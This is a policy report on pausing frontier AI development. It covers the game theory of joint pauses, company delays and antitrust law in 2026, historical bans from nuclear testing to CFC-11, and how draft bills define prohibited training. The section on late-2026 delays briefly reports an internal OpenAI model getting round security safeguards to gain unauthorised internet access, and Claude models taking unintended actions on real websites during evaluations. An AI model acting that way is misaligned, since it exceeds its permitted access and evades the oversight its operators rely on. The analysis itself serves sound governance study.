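Both companies like a joint pause best. Pausing alone is the worst result for a company, because it loses its lead and the dangerous work goes on elsewhere. If A expects B to pause, A gets a payoff of 4 by pausing too, instead of 3 by continuing. If A expects B to continue, A gets 2 by continuing, instead of 1 by pausing. Once both companies are pausing, or both are continuing, neither gains by switching alone.

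If *p* is the probability that B pauses, A's expected payoff is 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from continuing, so pausing is better for A only when *p* is above one half. With more companies, each one must be more likely to pause. If A has four rivals who decide independently, and one holdout is enough to make the pause fail, each rival must be at least 84 per cent likely to pause.

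Companies with these preferences mainly need a way to see what the others are doing. As the first step in Amodei's plan, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check whether it was keeping its commitments. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally in September, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the evaluators have started work.

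But continuing while the rival pauses may instead be worth 5, because the company that continues captures the market. Then each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Both end up with 2, although they would have had 4 if both had paused. Inspectors alone would not fix this, since each company would want to continue even if it knew the other had stopped. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would fix it, because each company would then do better by pausing, whatever the other does.

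Public statements do not reveal whether an AI company would join a rival's pause or exploit it. Executives who would exploit one still have an incentive to say they would join, if they expect the conditions for joining never to be met. Sacrifices that a company makes on its own are better evidence.

It is also unclear how much the companies would agree to. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, because the benefits are large and because he thinks it can be built safely. He wants a slower pace, agreed first among companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt at an agreement with China.

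### Delays and partial halts in late 2026

Two companies have voluntarily delayed training. OpenAI put off training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin the main phase of training for its next model until at least January. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 staff to safety work and that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial".

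In October, Anthropic had ordered a narrower pause, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported at the time that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. A pause like this does not affect training or sales, and it is easy to order because the company owns the tests and loses little commercially.

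The other November measure is a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, the company will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

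Critics think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of ability. Fourteen days for each generation would add only twelve weeks. The effective delay would be even shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to seek a deal with China, and resume slowly only if the talks failed.

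The US government may also have obtained a pause. According to a *New York Times* report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, asked the two companies to halt their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The NSA had made a similar effort with academics, who agreed around 1980 to submit papers for review before publication. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

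In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings but announced no pause. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the laboratories had complied with the NSA's reported request, and the NSA has since disputed reports that it made one, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

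If the request was made, it had one advantage over an open letter, because the agency making it could understand the work and knew which few companies were doing it. But secrecy meant that neither company could be sure from public information that its rival had stopped. Both had found weaknesses independently, so a halt at only one of them would have achieved little.

### Whether competition law allows a joint pause

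Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that pauses on its own does not violate it, and neither do several companies that pause at the same time for separate reasons. An agreement to pause is legally riskier. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals without weighing their benefits, including plain agreements to limit output, and a pact to hold back better models looks similar to those.

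Safety is a weak defence for agreements that restrict competition under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because a defendant cannot justify restricting competition by claiming that competition is harmful. Competitors have more freedom to develop safety standards together, so agreeing on a test for dangerous models carries less legal risk than agreeing on a date to stop work.

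Six days after Amodei's September essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Huamani reports that they accept that each company may slow down by itself, but claim that the leaders' public replies to the essay were part of an illegal agreement that would leave customers with less for their money. To win, they must prove that an agreement existed, and public approval of an idea does not by itself prove one. The suit may still discourage the detailed talks that a real pause would need.

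Lawyers disagree about whether Congress has to act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors about this, and one of the positions it offered them was that existing law can already recognise genuine, narrow cooperation on safety. AI companies have instead asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, because a pause on new models would let the leading companies keep selling their current ones without fear of a better product from a newcomer.

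Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A Justice Department letter promising not to prosecute would only partly protect companies, because customers could still sue and recover three times their losses if they won. The Defense Production Act offers more protection, because it lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But the government would have to initiate and supervise such an agreement, which is unlikely while the administration regards the idea as self-serving.

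A new exemption would have to protect companies from private and state lawsuits as well as federal ones. To address the complaint that it would shield incumbents from competition, Congress could limit the exemption to specified training or research for a fixed period, require an official to attend meetings between rivals, and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Congress would also need to decide whether newcomers could catch up during the pause or had to stop too. The companies also do business in Europe, where an American exemption would not protect them from competition law. They run much less risk by lobbying together for a compulsory pause, since American courts generally protect joint appeals to government even when the requested law would reduce competition.

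## Government bans and pauses: which held and which were broken

Governments have had mixed success in halting technologies by law or treaty. One ban has largely held for thirty years without formally taking effect. Others collapsed within days or were violated for more than a decade before outsiders could prove it. Much depended on whether outsiders could detect a breach and on what the offender stood to gain.

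### Nuclear testing

#### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded more than 200 nuclear bombs in the open air, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. In summer 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a halt to testing. Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that the experts concluded 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tonnes of TNT, and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. A day after they finished, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year from the start of treaty talks on 31 October, provided the Soviet Union did the same.

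All three countries rushed to test before the halt began. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests worldwide in 1958, about twice as many as in 1957. The Soviet Union conducted two more tests in November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the halt, and the Soviet tests stopped. None of the three exploded a bomb in 1959 or 1960. France, which had made no such promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

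The control posts were never built because the talks stalled over inspections. Earthquakes and underground explosions can look alike on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union at first insisted on an effective veto over each visit. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Without a treaty, either side could test with no penalty except that the other would test too.

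The voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, declared the United States free to resume testing after that date, though he promised to announce any resumption beforehand. The halt continued for the next twenty months because each side was reluctant to go first.

The United States also relied on a narrow definition of a test. In 1959 physicists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, realised that four types of bomb already in service might produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off their conventional explosive. They could not test the bombs, so they proposed firing versions with far too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear blast, adding a little more each time until a chain reaction just began. Eisenhower approved the plan but limited the nuclear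 energy released to the equivalent of one pound of high explosive, and the laboratory was told that this was "not a nuclear weapon test". *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) reports 35 such experiments at Los Alamos, the largest of which released the equivalent of four-tenths of a pound. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory knew of them until Eisenhower's science adviser published his memoirs in 1976.

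The safety case for these experiments was good. When a B-52 later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the conventional explosive in one of its bombs went off with no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt calculate that a serious nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely if Los Alamos had not changed the design. But one party had secretly written itself the exemption that allowed the experiments, so the other had no chance to object.

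During the moratorium, the Soviet Union prepared a large new area on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, for testing bombs of around 100 megatons, as Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues (2005) found in *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya*. On 10 July 1961, with a crisis growing over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. When one of them, Andrei Sakharov, argued that the tests were unnecessary, Khrushchev angrily rebuked him, according to Wellerstein (2021) in *An unearthly spectacle*. The Soviet government announced the decision on 30 August and resumed testing on 1 September. By the end of November it had carried out 24 atmospheric tests at Novaya Zemlya alone, including the largest human-made explosion ever, at 50 megatons or slightly more.

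The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September but waited until the following spring to test in the atmosphere. Less than a year into the halt, much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had moved to other work. The world total rose from 3 tests in 1960 to 71 in 1961 and 178 in 1962, which is still the record. The average from 1959 to 1962 was 63 tests a year, more than in 1957, so the moratorium probably postponed more tests than it prevented.

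Better detection of explosions would not have saved the nuclear test moratorium, because Moscow announced that it was leaving. The Americans could have used warning of Soviet preparations to test, but the moratorium did not forbid such preparations. A pause on AI training that let companies keep stockpiling chips would have the same weakness.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They still could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider as few as five or six, and Khrushchev had offered two or three. They therefore left underground testing legal and prohibited only tests that each superpower could detect from outside the other's territory. Both superpowers complied, moving their tests underground and continuing them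 for nearly thirty years.

#### The test ban treaty of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. It takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Almost every other country has joined, and CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation* counts 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. Meanwhile, the main nuclear powers observe testing moratoria that each declared on its own in the 1990s.

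In the thirty years since then, countries have carried out ten nuclear tests, compared with more than 2,000 in the half-century before, even though the treaty is not in force. India and Pakistan each carried out two in May 1998, and North Korea carried out six between 2006 and 2017. None of the three had signed the treaty. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan but lifted most of them within about three years. The UN Security Council has had sanctions on North Korea since its first test, but North Korea went on to test five more times.

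The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is nearly complete, although the treaty has not yet taken effect. Of 337 planned stations and laboratories, 307 are working. Their instruments record tremors in the ground and sound waves in the sea and air, and collect radioactive particles and gases. According to the CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, it detected all six North Korean nuclear tests and can detect any explosion equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

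The current dispute is about explosions below that size. In October 2025 President Trump ordered officials to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) reports that in February 2026 American officials accused Russia of experiments with a small nuclear yield, and China of a test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020. China had supposedly set off the device in a large underground chamber to muffle the shock. The American evidence was a magnitude 2.75 tremor recorded by a station in Kazakhstan, and the officials called it a "probable explosion". China denied the charge.

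The CTBTO first said that its network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. Eleven days later, the CTBTO (2026) reported two very small tremors, 12 seconds apart, both far too weak for anyone to establish the cause from this data alone. An inspection in 2020 might have settled the question, but nobody can demand one until the treaty is in force, and after six years there may be less to find.

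The experiments that the United States attributes to Russia are of the same general type as those the United States carried out in 1960 and 1961. Neither side in the 1958 moratorium had said how small an explosion counted as a test. The nuclear powers now agree that the test-ban treaty prohibits any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. This definition is much clearer, but instruments in other countries cannot detect an energy release equal to a few pounds of explosive. Tightening the limit to zero therefore allowed governments to accuse each other of violations too small for anyone to confirm.

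The nuclear test ban was still holding in October 2026, at least in public. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that no state was openly violating it and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. The United States was pressing China for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*). The NNSA, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads, set off conventional explosives under the Nevada desert on 30 September to improve its detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). The monitoring network also had money problems (The Brussels Times, 2026, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*).

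### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons, but allows work for protective or peaceful purposes. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members, originally including the Soviet Union, can veto an investigation.

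The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while enlarging its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that outwardly made vaccines and medicines. By the late 1980s the programme as a whole employed perhaps 60,000 people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in under a year. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were lying about it. Neither country was subject to inspections that could have persuaded them otherwise.

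The Soviet programme came close to exposure in April 1979, when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. The United States publicly said the following year that it suspected a breach, but it could not prove one, and some Western scientists found the official story plausible. The decisive evidence came only in 1994, when Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and his colleagues published a study in *Science* that mapped where the victims had been on a single day in April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

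By then insiders had revealed the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it in detail. The American and British governments privately pressed Moscow, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme and ordered an end to it. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed on mutual visits, but these lapsed within a few years and never reached the main Russian military laboratories. Nobody imposed a penalty for nearly two decades of violations, and the United States helped pay to dismantle Stepnogorsk.

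It is debatable whether inspections would have caught the Soviet programme. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that a weapons laboratory looks too much like a vaccine laboratory, so inspectors would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of honest drug companies. Iraq is evidence that inspections can work. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors found that it had imported tonnes more of the nutrients used to grow bacteria than its hospitals could have needed. In July 1995 Iraq admitted running an offensive programme and producing germs and toxins in bulk. But those inspectors had powers that the Security Council had forced on a defeated country and that the Soviet Union would never have accepted.

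Russia is the only state to have lodged a formal complaint with the Security Council under the Biological Weapons Convention since 1975. In 2022 it accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it.

### CFC-11

CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect that layer, required rich countries to stop producing the gas by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from minor exempted uses. Governments report their own production, and nobody inspects the factories on the treaty's behalf. But scientists can check the reports against the atmosphere, because foam-making releases some of the gas and it stays in the air for about fifty years.

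The check is a matter of bookkeeping. If *B* is the amount of the gas in the atmosphere and *T* its average lifetime, sunlight destroys about *B*/*T* of it each year. Emissions then follow from what scientists can measure:

emissions = yearly change in *B* + *B*/*T*

After production of CFC-11 stops, its concentration in the air should fall a little faster each year for a while, as old foam and refrigerators leak less. But in May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Changes in air circulation could have caused some of the slowdown, but the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, which pointed to a new source in the north. Montzka's team estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or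 a quarter, and suspected new production in eastern Asia.

Two groups investigated the lead in China within weeks. Reporters from *The New York Times* found foam makers in Shandong province who openly said they used the gas, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, got admissions from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced the gas using wind models and measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island. Eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not locate the source of the rest, because few stations measure the air from most other industrial regions.

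China had meanwhile sent inspectors to foam factories across the country and closed illegal production sites. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province sentenced the head of a foam company to ten months in prison for using about 850 tonnes of CFC-11, and fined the company 700,000 yuan, about $100,000. The other parties to the protocol never formally declared China in breach, although the treaty would have let them withhold aid or restrict trade.

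In two 2021 papers in *Nature*, Montzka's group and Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to 52,000 tonnes in 2019, and that annual emissions from eastern China were about 10,000 tonnes below their 2014 to 2017 level. The illegal production had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it, and most of it ended less than two years after that.

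Air sampling could only detect the breach, and it took the Chinese government to stop it. The government had strong reasons to act, because a few small foam makers were damaging its reputation for savings that didn't benefit the state. If it had wanted the gas for a weapon, it might have responded to the same measurements with years of denial, as the Soviet government did after the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

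### Dangerous virus research

Flu researchers had ended their own year-long pause in January 2013. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with anthrax and bird flu in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments often called gain-of-function research. The halt covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the severe lung diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful in mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. The government asked scientists who already had funding for such work to pause voluntarily.

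The pause initially stopped 21 projects at NIH. An agency head could exempt any that were "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security", and over the next three years NIH exempted ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. This was partly because the pause's definition was too broad. For example, it covered researchers who wanted to adapt the MERS virus to mice so that they could test vaccines and drugs.

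NIH relied on researchers' own descriptions of their work, which led to disputes about what the pause covered. The best-known dispute involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 NIH asked whether EcoHealth's plan to combine parts of different bat coronaviruses fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that it did not. NIH agreed, on condition that the group stop and report at once if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one such virus had become sicker than mice given the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. In January 2025 the government barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

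Like any funding halt, this one did not cover work that others paid for. Its replacement, a system of extra reviews that began when the pause ended in December 2017, had the same limit. In 2022 researchers at Boston University put the Omicron spike protein onto an earlier strain of the Covid virus. NIH, which had supported the laboratory, asked why it had not been told. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself, so it did not have to ask NIH.

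President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, again suspended federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, until a new policy was ready. It covers any infectious agent or toxin, whereas the 2014 pause named three kinds of virus, and it includes experiments that make a germ resistant to drugs. The penalties are also much harsher. An offender can lose current grants immediately and all federal life-science funding for up to five years, and the government may treat a breach by one researcher as a breach by the whole university. Grantees must also certify that they take no part in such research in foreign countries. If they certify this falsely, they can be sued for fraud for triple damages, and a whistleblower may bring the suit and receive a share of the money.

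NIH told grantees to search their own projects for forbidden work by 30 June 2025, and that summer it suspended dozens of projects, including several on tuberculosis. The order gave the White House science office 120 days to write the replacement policy, but the office missed the September 2025 deadline. Universities therefore had to apply the order's broad definition themselves, with all their federal life-science funding at stake. A penalty that large probably makes them stop legal work too. The order does not cover laboratories that take no federal money. It only called for a plan to govern their research, including proposals for the legislation officials would need.

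### Police use of facial recognition

Facial recognition software compares a photograph with a database of faces and returns likely matches. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other departments from using the software, and around twenty cities and counties followed. San Francisco's ordinance also forbids departments to use information that came from the software, although it excuses an officer who receives such information without asking for it. Residents can sue for a court order to stop a violation, but the officer is not fined.

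A facial recognition search takes seconds and leaves no public trace, so outsiders have learned of breaches mainly from court files and police records. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2024 that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run searches for them at least five times since the city's ban. The police said that none had produced a match and that the requests had broken the rules, but the city did not penalize the department. In Austin, Texas, which restricted the technology in 2020, officers had received the results of at least 13 searches from police in the nearby suburb of Leander.

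New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, then allowed it in 2022 for finding specific suspects in violent crimes. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that for two years officers had been getting automatic alerts on their phones from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned passers-by for people on a watch list. The alerts contributed to at least 34 arrests. The police superintendent suspended the alerts the month before the story appeared.

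These counts are small for cities with thousands of officers, and the bans may well have prevented many more searches than they failed to stop. Nobody knows whether they did, because an officer who phones a friend in another department creates no record for a reporter to request. In all three cities, someone the ban did not cover had the same tool and was willing to help. Boston's 2020 ordinance addresses this by letting its police use evidence that another agency produced with facial recognition only if Boston did not ask for it. A ban on training AI models would need a similar clause for companies that commission the work from someone else.

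### Comparing the cases

| Case | Visibility of a breach | Penalty | Reward for breaking the rule | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | High for large explosions, none for tiny ones | The other side resumes | High, military | None agreed; the US secretly exempted tiny yields |
| Nuclear tests since 1996 | High above about 500 tonnes | Sanctions by other states, unevenly applied | Low for experienced powers, high for new ones | None |
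| Biological weapons | Very low | None in practice | High, military | Protective and peaceful work |
| CFC-11 | High, after a delay of years | Closure, fines and prison under Chinese law | Modest, commercial | Minor uses |
| Virus research, 2014–17 | Low; relied on researchers' own accounts | Loss of funding | Scientific more than commercial | 10 of 21 projects |
| Police facial recognition | Low | A resident's lawsuit | An easier investigation | Vary by city |

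The two bans in the table with the best results, on CFC-11 and on nuclear tests since 1996, both had good monitoring, but there was also less to gain from breaking them, so visibility alone may not explain their success. By 1996 the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out more than 1,700 tests between them, and could maintain their weapons with computer models and experiments below the nuclear threshold. North Korea had no such experience, and it tested six times even though the monitoring network could detect the explosions. The Soviet Union also tested openly in 1961, when it had a great deal to gain.

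Five cases cannot separate these explanations, because visibility, penalty and reward changed together from one case to the next. The cases are also a biased sample. They were chosen because they have good records, which exist largely because somebody broke the rule and was found out. Few historians study bans that people quietly obeyed, and a breach that stayed secret would look the same as compliance. The "low" entries in the table may therefore omit many violations.

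None of the five closely resembles AI either. The only commercial offenders were small foam makers saving money on an ingredient. A company that broke an AI pause might hope to gain a lead worth many billions of dollars, and its government might support it because it wanted the same lead for military reasons.

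## Deciding what to prohibit, for how long and with what exemptions

A chemist can identify CFC-11 from a sample of foam, so a ban on the gas needs little definition. No comparable test exists for dangerous AI, so anyone drafting a pause must choose something else to forbid. The bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez restricts data centres. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) restricts training runs. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current techniques. The British bill and the American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act forbid AI with certain abilities, though the latter also temporarily halts advanced development.

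### Limits on buildings

The U.S. Senate's official text of the data centre bill covers any site, whatever its size, that companies use "for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale". It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts, if they have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

An inspector can check the power and cooling figures against a site's electrical plans. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so a rack with two such servers reaches the limit, while racks for websites and email usually draw much less. A developer could stay under the limit by putting one air-cooled server in each rack, but would need a larger building. The bill would then cover the site only through the words "at scale", which it does not define. A court might have to decide whether they mean a thousand chips or a hundred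 thousand.

The bill counts connected sites under common control as one, so a company could not divide a campus into halves of 19 megawatts each. Two unrelated landlords could still build next door to each other and rent their chips to the same AI company.

The halt applies to "upgrading" as well as construction, which should stop owners from filling old buildings with faster chips. The bill does not define "upgrading" either, so it is unclear whether an owner could replace a broken chip with a newer, faster one if the manufacturer no longer sells the old model.

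### Limits on training runs

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could carry out smaller runs freely. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be kept at a monitored site.

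The MIRI team would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A developer can, however, estimate in advance how many operations the training will take. Counting operations still needs careful rules, because a chip can perform about twice as many per second in a less precise number format. The draft counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a standard format, whichever is higher.

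By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and anyone could download many of them. The draft allows people to keep using these models but limits further training to 10^23 operations per run. A developer could therefore ask to carry out several runs just below the limit on the same model. Inspectors would see the requests, but a rule that counted all of a model's training together would be safer.

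The limit of 10^24 operations is deliberately low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as many. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows at what scale danger begins, and they want a margin in case training methods improve. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what its members already had, and navies scrapped dozens of large warships to comply. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would start at 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act also uses that figure, but only to impose extra duties on developers.

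The table below shows how long each run would take, assuming a chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, achieves 40 per cent of that speed and draws 1.4 kilowatts.

| Hardware | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s (22 kilowatts) | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years |
| 1,000 H100s (1.4 megawatts) | 7 hours | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 14,300 H100s (20 megawatts) | 29 minutes | 2 days | 20 days |

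The MIRI draft's limits on chips and on training work well together, because the owner of an unmonitored cluster would need five years to break the main training limit. Scher and colleagues get shorter times, 7.3 days for 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24, because they assume that the chips use a less precise number format and run at 50 per cent of capacity. Two years is still a long time to keep an illegal run going, but it leaves a much smaller safety margin than five.

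The data centre bill sets a 20-megawatt limit, but it would not stop an existing site of that size from carrying out about 180 runs of 10^24 operations a year.

### Limits on what AI can do

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the British bill, defines superintelligence without mentioning intelligence, as any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar instead proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. According to Cappelletti, the bill they unveiled later that month covers a system that exceeds human ability. Without the word "match", a system exactly as good as human experts would fall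 outside that part of the definition, even if its owner could run a million copies.

An inspector could not safely test whether a system meets either definition, because testing whether it can defeat the army, for example, would mean letting it try. Both bills therefore also restrict abilities that might appear earlier, which they call precursors.

The British draft lists four such skills: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Each counts only if the AI can do it without meaningful human direction. Ministers would have to set precautions that developers must take to avoid improving these skills, including filtering the training data. These precautions could affect much more than weapons research, because a model that gets better at finding software bugs usually also gets better at hacking.

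The American bill is stricter. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the ability "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include the ability to deceive humans and the system's ability to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call.

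Reason objects that this would outlaw today's AI. The sponsors' press release says current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and the bill lists both abilities as precursors. The bill's wording makes the objection hard to answer. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. But a hospital that depends on a leading general-purpose model could lose it if the model can also deceive people. The sponsors could narrow the rule by setting a minimum score on a specified test for each ability, although a developer might then train a model to score just below it.

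In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, and thought it might attract Republican support. The September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it. The British draft's ban on automated AI research is a usable starting point. It would forbid developers to pursue AI that chooses or materially influences the aims or methods of AI research, unless a person has specified or approved those aims or methods "in advance of each material stage". A laboratory could probably comply by having an employee click "approve" at each stage without understanding the plan.

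A limit on the number of operations is easy to apply, but it can cover a large, harmless weather model and miss a small model that is good at designing viruses. The MIRI draft combines the two approaches. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, then presumes that anyone who exceeds the numerical limits without permission is trying to build it. An enforcer would need to prove only the number of operations and the lack of permission.

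### How a fixed limit weakens

If better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *T* operations allows a model that would have taken this many at the start:

*T* × *r*^*t*

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that *r* was about 3 for language models, and Scher and colleagues use that figure. The table applies this value of *r* and three alternatives to a limit of 10^24 operations.

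| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until the limit allows what now takes 10^25 | Equivalent of the limit after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 1 × 10^27 |
| 9-fold | 1.0 | 6 × 10^28 |

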